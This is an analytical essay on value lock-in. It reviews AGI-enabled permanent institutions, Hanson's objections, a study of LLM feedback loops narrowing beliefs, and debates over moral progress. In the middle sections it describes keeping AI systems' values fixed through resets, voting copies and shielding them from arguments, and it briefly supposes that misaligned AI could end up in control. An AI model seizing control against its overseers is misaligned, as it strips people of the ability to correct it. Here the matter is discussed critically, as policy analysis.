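*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines global value lock-in as lasting at least millions of years. Half of all constitutions fail within 18 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million, roughly 55,000 times lower than a typical constitution's. The paper argues that AGI could make institutions this durable by removing the main reasons states have failed in the past.

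Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion as causes of past instability. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems would not age, and a government with automated soldiers would not have to worry about desertion. So they don't think past failures are strong evidence that stability will remain impossible.

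Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument starts with storing values. The island's founders can write down a charter, but they can't write down what they would think about every situation their descendants will face. They make the same point about the Bible, since nobody can ask its writers about new technologies. With AGI, the founders could also leave a mind, such as an emulation of a founder's brain or an AI that had asked the founders at length how their rules should apply to difficult cases.

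A computer can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

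The institution also needs agents to act on the stored values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems could do everything its survival depends on, if people learn to align them, which means making them reliably pursue the intended goals. They acknowledge that this problem is unsolved but think lock-in requires only an easier version of it, partly because the systems would need only human-level ability. A dominant institution could also ban competing AI and test its own for as long as it liked, and it might tolerate small errors in its systems' values. They also think misaligned systems could end up in control if people build ever more capable AI without solving alignment. That would defeat the founders' plan without giving their descendants any more freedom.

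Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that an institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and ask whether anyone could overthrow it. As an extreme precaution, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years at those rates would reduce the cost to between about $300 and $15,000 a year. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

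Natural disasters probably wouldn't stop value lock-in either. Ord estimates the risk of a natural catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years would be about 37 per cent. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block out the sun and kill crops. AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored energy wouldn't need crops, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect them to be much harder to wipe out.

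### Keeping the institution's values from drifting

Perfect copying preserves stored data, but an AI that governs for centuries has to learn new things. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning could change those goals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several ways to prevent this. When the institution faces a difficult decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and see whether they reach the same answer. It could also frequently return its working systems to an earlier, well-tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise any that need to learn for longer. They add that some of these measures would be seriously unethical if applied to human minds, and might wrong AI systems too.

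If copies occasionally change their values at random, the institution can let many of them vote and follow the majority. But this works only if they change for unrelated reasons. Suppose the islanders discover an argument against the faith that has a 60 per cent chance of persuading any given copy. If 101 copies hear it and vote, there is a 98 per cent chance that most of them will reject the faith. Adding more voters would make a change of values more likely.

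To deal with this, the institution could describe the persuaded copies' views to a fresh copy and ask whether it objects. If the problem continued, it could keep its systems away from the argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a very cautious institution might stop philosophical inquiry altogether, or even all technological and social change. It would then face few situations its founders had not considered.

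On the island, this would mean treating a good argument against the faith as a fault to repair. The method would work equally well whether the founders' values were good or terrible. This is a serious problem on the knowledge version of the objection, because the institution would be most stable if it prevented anyone from finding out that the founders were wrong.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their arguments about storage and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could stagnate. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable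 for a trillion years. They think the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20 per cent probability that this is feasible.

These are probabilities that people could build such a society, not that they will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals they could not later change. If there were a 60 per cent chance that such an institution is feasible and a 10 per cent chance that anyone able to build it would want to, the chance of getting one this way would be 6 per cent. But they also think values might become stable without much deliberate effort, for instance if people stopped dying of old age, no major technologies were left to invent, and anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal.

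### Hanson's doubts about immortality

MacAskill thinks that AI systems able to copy themselves indefinitely could keep a ruling ideology in place for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson doubts this, partly because firms and nations change their values even though they outlive their members. In his Overcoming Bias post, he adds that software can last forever, but its values often change and it "rots", meaning roughly that it works less and less well as the systems around it change.

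He also argues that immortality doesn't give anyone power over others. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. A world of immortal AI systems could be just as divided.

Some evidence from politics suggests that longer lives add little stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the replacement of dead leaders was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both claims can be true, since most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and a party that survives its leaders can still change its views when they die.

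Hanson seems right that immortality is not enough, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on much more than that. A firm can't bring back its founder for every difficult decision, but an institution that could reset its AI systems could do something very similar.

The comparison with software is harder to answer. A stored copy of a program from 1990 is still exactly the same program, but few people could run a business on it today. A fresh copy of the founders' AI would share their values but know little about the present, while an experienced copy would know more but might have drifted. The institution needs to update its systems' knowledge without changing their values. Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt that an AI's values will be separate enough from the rest of it to allow this. This is also one of the steps Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure about, so they and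 Hanson disagree less on this point than it first appears.

They differ more about whether any institution would become dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider what would happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create one. They suggest that countries could reach such agreements more easily if they could build an AI to enforce the terms. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to a permanent takeover, the one in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that an institution could last forever, but most founders would be satisfied if their charter lasted a billion years.

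The evidence supports a limited version of the worry about ruling the unborn. People have sometimes bound their successors for a century or two, usually with help from later judges and officials. They have no proven way to bind people ten thousand years from now, and the technology that might allow it depends on solving problems that are still open. Someone who writes a constitution or endows a charity today has little reason to fear ruling the distant future.

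This uncertainty weakens the case for lock-in more than it weakens the objection. A permanent ban on dangerous weapons is useful only if it works, so its defenders need a method that is likely to succeed, whereas their critics need only a serious risk that somebody will succeed. If the founders of plan A tried to build an institution that nobody could ever remove, a 20 per cent chance of success would give the other islanders a strong reason to stop them.

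### Whether AI already narrows what people believe

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone building an institution to preserve them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could make a whole population more confident in views it already holds, even if they are false.

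In one mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making her own noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which bases its estimate on everybody's beliefs. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the AI, and later count that evidence again.

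Suppose there are N − 1 people and one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as her own. The group becomes permanently confident in a false estimate when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. If both are 0.11, the product of the two weights and the number of people is 1.21, so old evidence counts for 1.21 times as much after each trip from the people to the AI and back. After ten trips it counts for nearly seven times as much. New measurements then have less and less effect, however accurate they are. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81, so old errors fade and everyone eventually reaches the truth.

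The error is permanent only if trust remains high. According to the model's equations, if people's trust in the AI later fell enough to bring the product below 1, the repeated evidence would lose its influence and their own measurements would correct them. If they realised they had been trusting the AI too much, they could escape in a way that people living under a dominant institution could not. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people, both of which Qiu and colleagues say could work against lock-in.

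A second test simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which summarised the group's views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce agreement but is weak evidence about real people. The simulated people received no new evidence about the world, and since they were all copies of one model, they may have shared its tendencies.

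Qiu and colleagues also studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated uses, then picked out ideas about morality, politics or religion in what people wrote. To measure diversity, they arranged the ideas in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and calculated how far apart two randomly chosen ideas usually were.

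If the loop is real, diversity should start falling faster when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. The researchers looked for a sudden change in the trend on the dates of these updates, since most other influences would change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards by a statistically significant amount at all three updates they could test, two of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, but the results for the last GPT-3.5 update were mixed.

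The overall trends were less clear. The diversity of moral, political and religious ideas fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers then followed the most active 1 per cent of users to check whether the updates had simply attracted different people. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and neither was in the main measure.

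Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell when it did. The conversations also show only what people wrote to a chatbot, and someone who stops asking it about religion may have the same beliefs as before. A stronger test would randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and track their beliefs over time. The researchers suggest doing this with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers. Even that test would cover only months or years. It could show that people's beliefs had narrowed, but it couldn't show whether their grandchildren would be able to change them.

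## Whether values left free to change get better or worse

People who can still change their beliefs may change them for the better or for the worse. The founders who compared fixing their values now with waiting preferred to wait only because they expected their descendants to know more. If they thought later islanders would lose good values as readily as gain them, they would have a reason to fix their own values even if they expected no rivals. Someone who holds the power version thinks later people are entitled to decide in either case, but would still want to know what harm that is likely to do.

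### Judging the past by the present

The usual argument for waiting to lock in values is based on past mistakes. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, point out that if people had locked in the dominant values of the 18th century, we would still have slavery and that century's treatment of women. A lock-in a hundred years later would have kept women from voting almost everywhere. Most generations have held some views that their descendants found appalling, and we have no special reason to think ours is an exception.

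We use our own values to count the mistakes, which is a problem because people tend to approve of where their history led. In *Will MacAskill*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill says that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

Suppose the island's morality consists of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Each generation reopens one of them at random and settles it by tossing a coin. On average, people in the 20th generation will share 9.5 answers with their parents, 6.7 with the people ten generations before them, and 5.6 with the founders. The islanders will seem to them to have grown steadily wiser for 500 years. The same calculation works forwards, so if they could see their descendants' answers, they would think that morality was about to decline, much like Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800.

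Past moral errors show that values change a great deal, but not that they improve when people are free to change them. This supports locking in values now less than it may seem to, because if our ancestors arrived at our values more or less by chance, we have no reason to think those values are worth preserving. To justify locking them in, we would have to believe that values have improved up to now and are about to stop improving.

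### Reason as a weak force

MacAskill doesn't think moral change is random. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes from his book, he says the most important ways to improve moral views are "reason, reflection, and empathy", and persuading others by these means. As Stein describes his position, later generations will probably have more insight than we do, just as we have more than earlier ones. But on the podcast, MacAskill says that the best arguments are only one influence on what people believe, and "a weak force, unfortunately". The long reflection is supposed to give those arguments more time to influence people.

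His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether waiting might then be dangerous, because if we have been lucky, a thousand more years of change could bring our values back towards the average. MacAskill thinks we have done better than average. He says feminism, liberalism, democracy and the abolition of slavery are all gains we might never have had.

Patel's worry is easier to assess if we assume the islanders debate each reopened question and get it right 60 per cent of the time. If the founders had four of the ten answers right, their descendants would have about 5.8 right after 20 generations. If the founders had nine right, their descendants would have only about 6.4. Debate produces more right answers than tossing a coin in both cases, but in the second case the islanders would have had more right if they had never reopened any questions.

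Waiting therefore improves values only if free debate gets answers right more often than we already do. Nobody can measure either rate, and which is higher may depend on the question. We might be right about slavery and badly wrong about animals, in which case it would make sense to lock in the first answer and leave the second open. But we would have to identify which of our answers are right, and being sure of them isn't enough, since many 18th-century planters were sure that slavery was acceptable.

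### What ended slavery

MacAskill's main historical example is abolition. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that industrialisation was making slavery less profitable, so the abolitionists only ended an institution already in decline. Few historians still accept this. According to HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy, almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. MacAskill agrees, and credits thinkers, politicians, formerly enslaved activists and enslaved rebels with ending slavery.

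Much of the research he relied on came from the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown says the British abolition movement began in the late 1780s, when the slave trade was flourishing. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century, and that no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that he believes there are "very nearby worlds" in which abolitionism never took off. He is more careful in the Asterisk interview, where he denies that abolition was inevitable but adds that he isn't calling it unlikely or highly contingent.

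Brown gives moral argument a fairly small part in the rise of abolitionism. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. This suggests that both already thought slavery was wrong, though neither did much about it. The American Revolution then made it a political issue. The Quakers had first turned against slaveholding partly to keep their own community pure, and Thomas Clarkson, England's most important abolitionist, wanted to make a name for himself. Arguments had some effect, since people began to ridicule the old legal claim that slaves were prisoners taken in a just war whose captors had spared their lives. But Brown stresses the wide gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks we know is cruel and do anyway.

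This history supports both sides. If abolition needed a revolution, a religious minority and the British navy, then people left free to debate might have kept slavery for much longer, which is a reason to make such a lucky gain permanent. But if slaveholders in 1750 had been able to make their property rights permanent, the campaign could not have succeeded. Abolition is also only one case, over a fairly short timescale. An Asterisk review of MacAskill's book accepts that slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer without the abolitionists, but doubts that this tells us much about influencing the very distant future.

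The direct evidence that reasoning improves moral beliefs is weak. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's theory that people make moral progress by noticing that they treat similar cases differently. Kumar and Campbell cite experiments in which people judge two ways of saving five people, one that involves pushing someone to their death and one that kills someone as a side effect. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two alike, perhaps because they saw that consistency required it. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations fit the result at least as well, and that we may learn little from such dilemmas about how people come to accept racial or sexual equality. They conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

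Reasoning could change many people's minds directly, or it could persuade a few people whose views then spread through prestige, law or conformity. Abolition seems to fit the second pattern better, since British power did much to spread it. But prestige and law can spread a bad view just as well as a good one, so this kind of progress depends on who happens to be influential.

### Hanson on wealth and drift

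Hanson doubts that deliberation has done much to change values. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, also on Overcoming Bias, he compares morality with statistics. When someone uses a new statistical test, we can usually find out who invented it and how it spread, and see that it does something older tests could not. But the moral arguments people cite look much like ones thinkers knew long before, so he suspects people mostly use them to justify what they would have done anyway.

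He thinks morality is more like arranging a home. We prefer our homes to those of past centuries mainly because they are bigger and better equipped, and hardly at all because anyone discovered where to put the furniture. Similarly, people may behave better now because being richer and safer makes it easier. The rest of the apparent progress could be drift, which we mistake for improvement because we judge the past by current standards.

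Hanson's test seems too strict. An old argument can have new effects if someone finds a better way to make people listen. Abolitionists widely distributed a 1787 diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed 454 people packed into its hold. Clarkson thought it horrified everyone who saw it. Historians can trace the diagram much as they can a statistical test. The diagram worked more through empathy than argument, but MacAskill counts empathy too.

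Wealth is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares moral change to the decline of ornate clothing. Once factories made such clothing cheap, it no longer showed that the wearer was rich, so fashionable people everywhere began to dress plainly. Nobody concludes from this that plain clothes are objectively correct. Many countries could have become more liberal for a similar reason, so their shift in the same direction is weak evidence that the direction was right.

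If wealth and safety produced our values, hardship might undo them. In *Naturalizing Moral Regression*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell predict that people will tend to narrow their moral concern again if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned. Demagogues can therefore cause a reversal by inventing a threat. This gives the island's founders a reason to ban slavery in a good year, before a famine tempts anyone to bring it back, and at least as strong a reason to store grain so that a bad harvest doesn't become a famine.

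Hanson's more recent worry is cultural drift. In a 2024 talk, summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he argues that competition between species matters more to evolution than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. In the past, he says, there were many cultures, and war and famine removed those with harmful customs. Now there are far fewer cultures and fewer such disasters, while customs within each culture change quickly. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, writes that these changes are "not mostly driven by reason". He discusses falling fertility as one symptom. If every generation of islanders were two-thirds the size of the last, the original three hundred would have about five descendants in the tenth.

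Value drift usually means a change in values that better reasons or evidence did not cause, but Hanson uses the term for changes that do not help a culture survive. A warlike faith that spreads by conquest is not drifting in his sense, even though nobody has been given a good reason to believe it. Islanders who decided after careful thought to have fewer children might be drifting in his sense but not in the usual one. One commenter on Overcoming Bias asks what it could mean for a value to be maladaptive. Hanson has given people who care about their culture's survival a reason to worry, but he hasn't shown that the values most likely to survive are good ones. He has noted that many people want to limit competition between cultures because they fear the best values would lose.

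### Why good intentions may not be enough

MacAskill is hopeful about the future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even people who commit atrocities usually want something else, such as power. He infers that the best futures are much more likely than the worst ones. Persson and Savulescu accept the point about motives but reject the conclusion, because doing harm is much easier than doing good.

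Living bodies and ecosystems work only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. If a well depends on 20 parts and each has a 2 per cent chance of breaking this year, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one will break. Persson and Savulescu point out that almost any driver could kill or injure many people today by driving into a crowd, but could hardly save as many. Technology has given us weapons that could kill billions, and nothing that could do a comparable amount of good.

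People can cause disasters without being malicious. They favour themselves and those close to them, and can do great harm to others for small benefits. They can also cause harm by accident. There are more ways for things to go badly than well, so unforeseen effects will usually make things worse, particularly when huge numbers of people use powerful technology.

Harm also tends to be larger and last longer than benefit. MacAskill himself accepts that the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones. A good life needs constant upkeep, while death and many injuries are permanent. Persson and Savulescu think that even if civilisation recovered from a catastrophe, the recovery might not make up for the suffering. They write that if such catastrophes were certain, it would be better for human life to end painlessly first.

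Their argument is a good reply to MacAskill's point about motives, but it is mainly about outcomes, which could get worse even as values improved if weapons improved faster. The argument also has difficulty explaining why most people now have lives worth living, which Persson and Savulescu grant for the sake of argument. If harm is so much easier, people must have become rather good at preventing and repairing it. Perhaps the best response is that our ancestors could survive their mistakes, whereas a war with modern weapons might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

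Persson and Savulescu agree with MacAskill that values can lock in, and that this could help if the values were good. But they see a danger in his proposal to lock in openness, which they interpret as locking in tolerance. A tolerant society has to put up with intolerant movements, and if one of them wins, it may lock in its own values far more completely.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that longtermism could become the value the whole world locks in. It would first have to become a leading ideal everywhere, and MacAskill admits that distant generations are too abstract to move people as nearer problems do. MacAskill himself took a long time to accept longtermism, so they expect less of people who are less informed and less morally motivated. They think humanity needs moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make people less partial to themselves and their own time, and perhaps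 cognitive enhancement to help people foresee the effects of their actions.

This remedy brings back the objection to ruling the unborn, because a generation that altered its descendants' motives would have the power that Lewis feared, even if it only made them kinder. The enhancers would also be biased themselves, and no better than people today at predicting the results. By Persson and Savulescu's own argument, the enhancers' mistakes would be more likely to do harm than good.

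### Whether reflective people would agree

The case for waiting is strongest if people who reflect well enough would all reach the same conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to agree on what makes the future good, be right about it, and want to act on it. If so, even a global dictator might eventually work out what was best and do it. That would satisfy someone who cares only about the knowledge version, but almost no one who holds the power version.

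MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of agreement is unlikely. People with very different outlooks now agree about health and wealth, but largely because these are useful for almost any goal. As people got all the health and wealth they could use, they would turn to what they wanted for its own sake, and they might disagree completely about that. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who leave the same spot are still close together after walking 10 metres each but may be far apart after 100 miles.

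They also don't think the recent spread of liberal values shows that people are approaching the truth. It could be a single wave that might not have happened, a product of industrial economies, or the result of pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy after the US government had put intense pressure on the Church to give it up. Even a real mechanism of progress might leave some groups out. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and organising, but the 200 million or so chickens slaughtered every day can't do that, and neither can people who don't exist yet.

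Whether objective moral truths exist makes less difference than one might expect. If they do, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the truth would probably strike most people as strange, so people might not act on it even if they learned it. If believing a moral truth always motivated people to act on it, they might choose not to learn it. If there are no such truths, people who begin with different intuitions have no obvious reason to arrive at the same values. Even two people who decide that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and what kind of mind should have them.

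Without a common end point, waiting is no longer a way to find the right answer. If the founders of plan A predicted that their descendants would sincerely reject the faith after a thousand years of reflection, this would be a loss by the founders' own values, and they would have more reason to lock in the faith now. But every group on the island with a different faith would have the same reason to lock in its own, and none could claim that everyone would eventually agree with it. Anyone who finds the power version at all persuasive would therefore find it harder to justify imposing a charter.

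MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. If most people wanted an ordinary happy society and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies we can reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society with plenty of each. But groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes have much less to trade. For example, if two groups each want every temple for their own god, each would do better to bargain with someone who only wants to protect forests than with the other group.

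Compromise can also fail because of threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get concessions from someone who does. If a few such threats were carried out, they could destroy much of the bargain's value. Compromise also requires that many people hold power and that majorities cannot ban what minorities value most. On the island, this supports plan B's limits on the majority, but it doesn't require those limits to be permanent. Even with the limits, people not yet born could not take part in the negotiations.

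These arguments have made MacAskill somewhat more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. He now says 5 to 10 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person could do more good by assuming that people can converge, and improving the conditions for it, than by seeking power for herself, which might seem best if people never converge. Their reason is that someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still control only a ten-millionth. This is reasonable for a person with little power, but it would be less persuasive to a government that already had a third of the world's power.

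### How to tell progress from drift

One useful kind of evidence, which people with different values could all accept, would be societies that made the same change independently. If ten isolated islands each had an even chance of giving up slavery by drift, the probability that all ten would do so is about 1 in 1,000. But the ten would count as only one case if a single navy forced them all to give it up, or if they all gave it up because they had become rich. Brown's account of British pressure suggests that the worldwide ban on slavery includes far fewer independent cases than countries. New independent cases may also be scarce, since Schliesser notes that MacAskill himself writes of a "single global culture".

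Researchers could instead look at what came before a change. If reasoning caused it, they should find three patterns that drift would not predict. Among equally rich and safe places, beliefs should have changed soonest where people had corrected a relevant factual mistake and could argue freely. The change should also survive a recession better than one that depended on wealth. Among people who understood both views well and had lived under each, more should have moved in one direction than in the other.

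Such tests judge a change by how it happened, not by what people came to believe. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer criticises a theory of progress that does the same. He suspects that its author is uneasy about making substantive moral judgments at all, and he sees no need for that unease. His criticism seems right when the question is what counts as progress, but the tests could still help people who cannot agree on that.

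Even perfect evidence of how people reason would not be enough to show whether their values had improved. Suppose an islander notices that she condemns enslaving her neighbours but accepts enslaving strangers. She can become consistent by condemning both or by accepting both. A complete record of her thinking might show that she reasoned with equal care in either case, so we would need to make a moral judgement about slavery itself to call only one of these changes progress.
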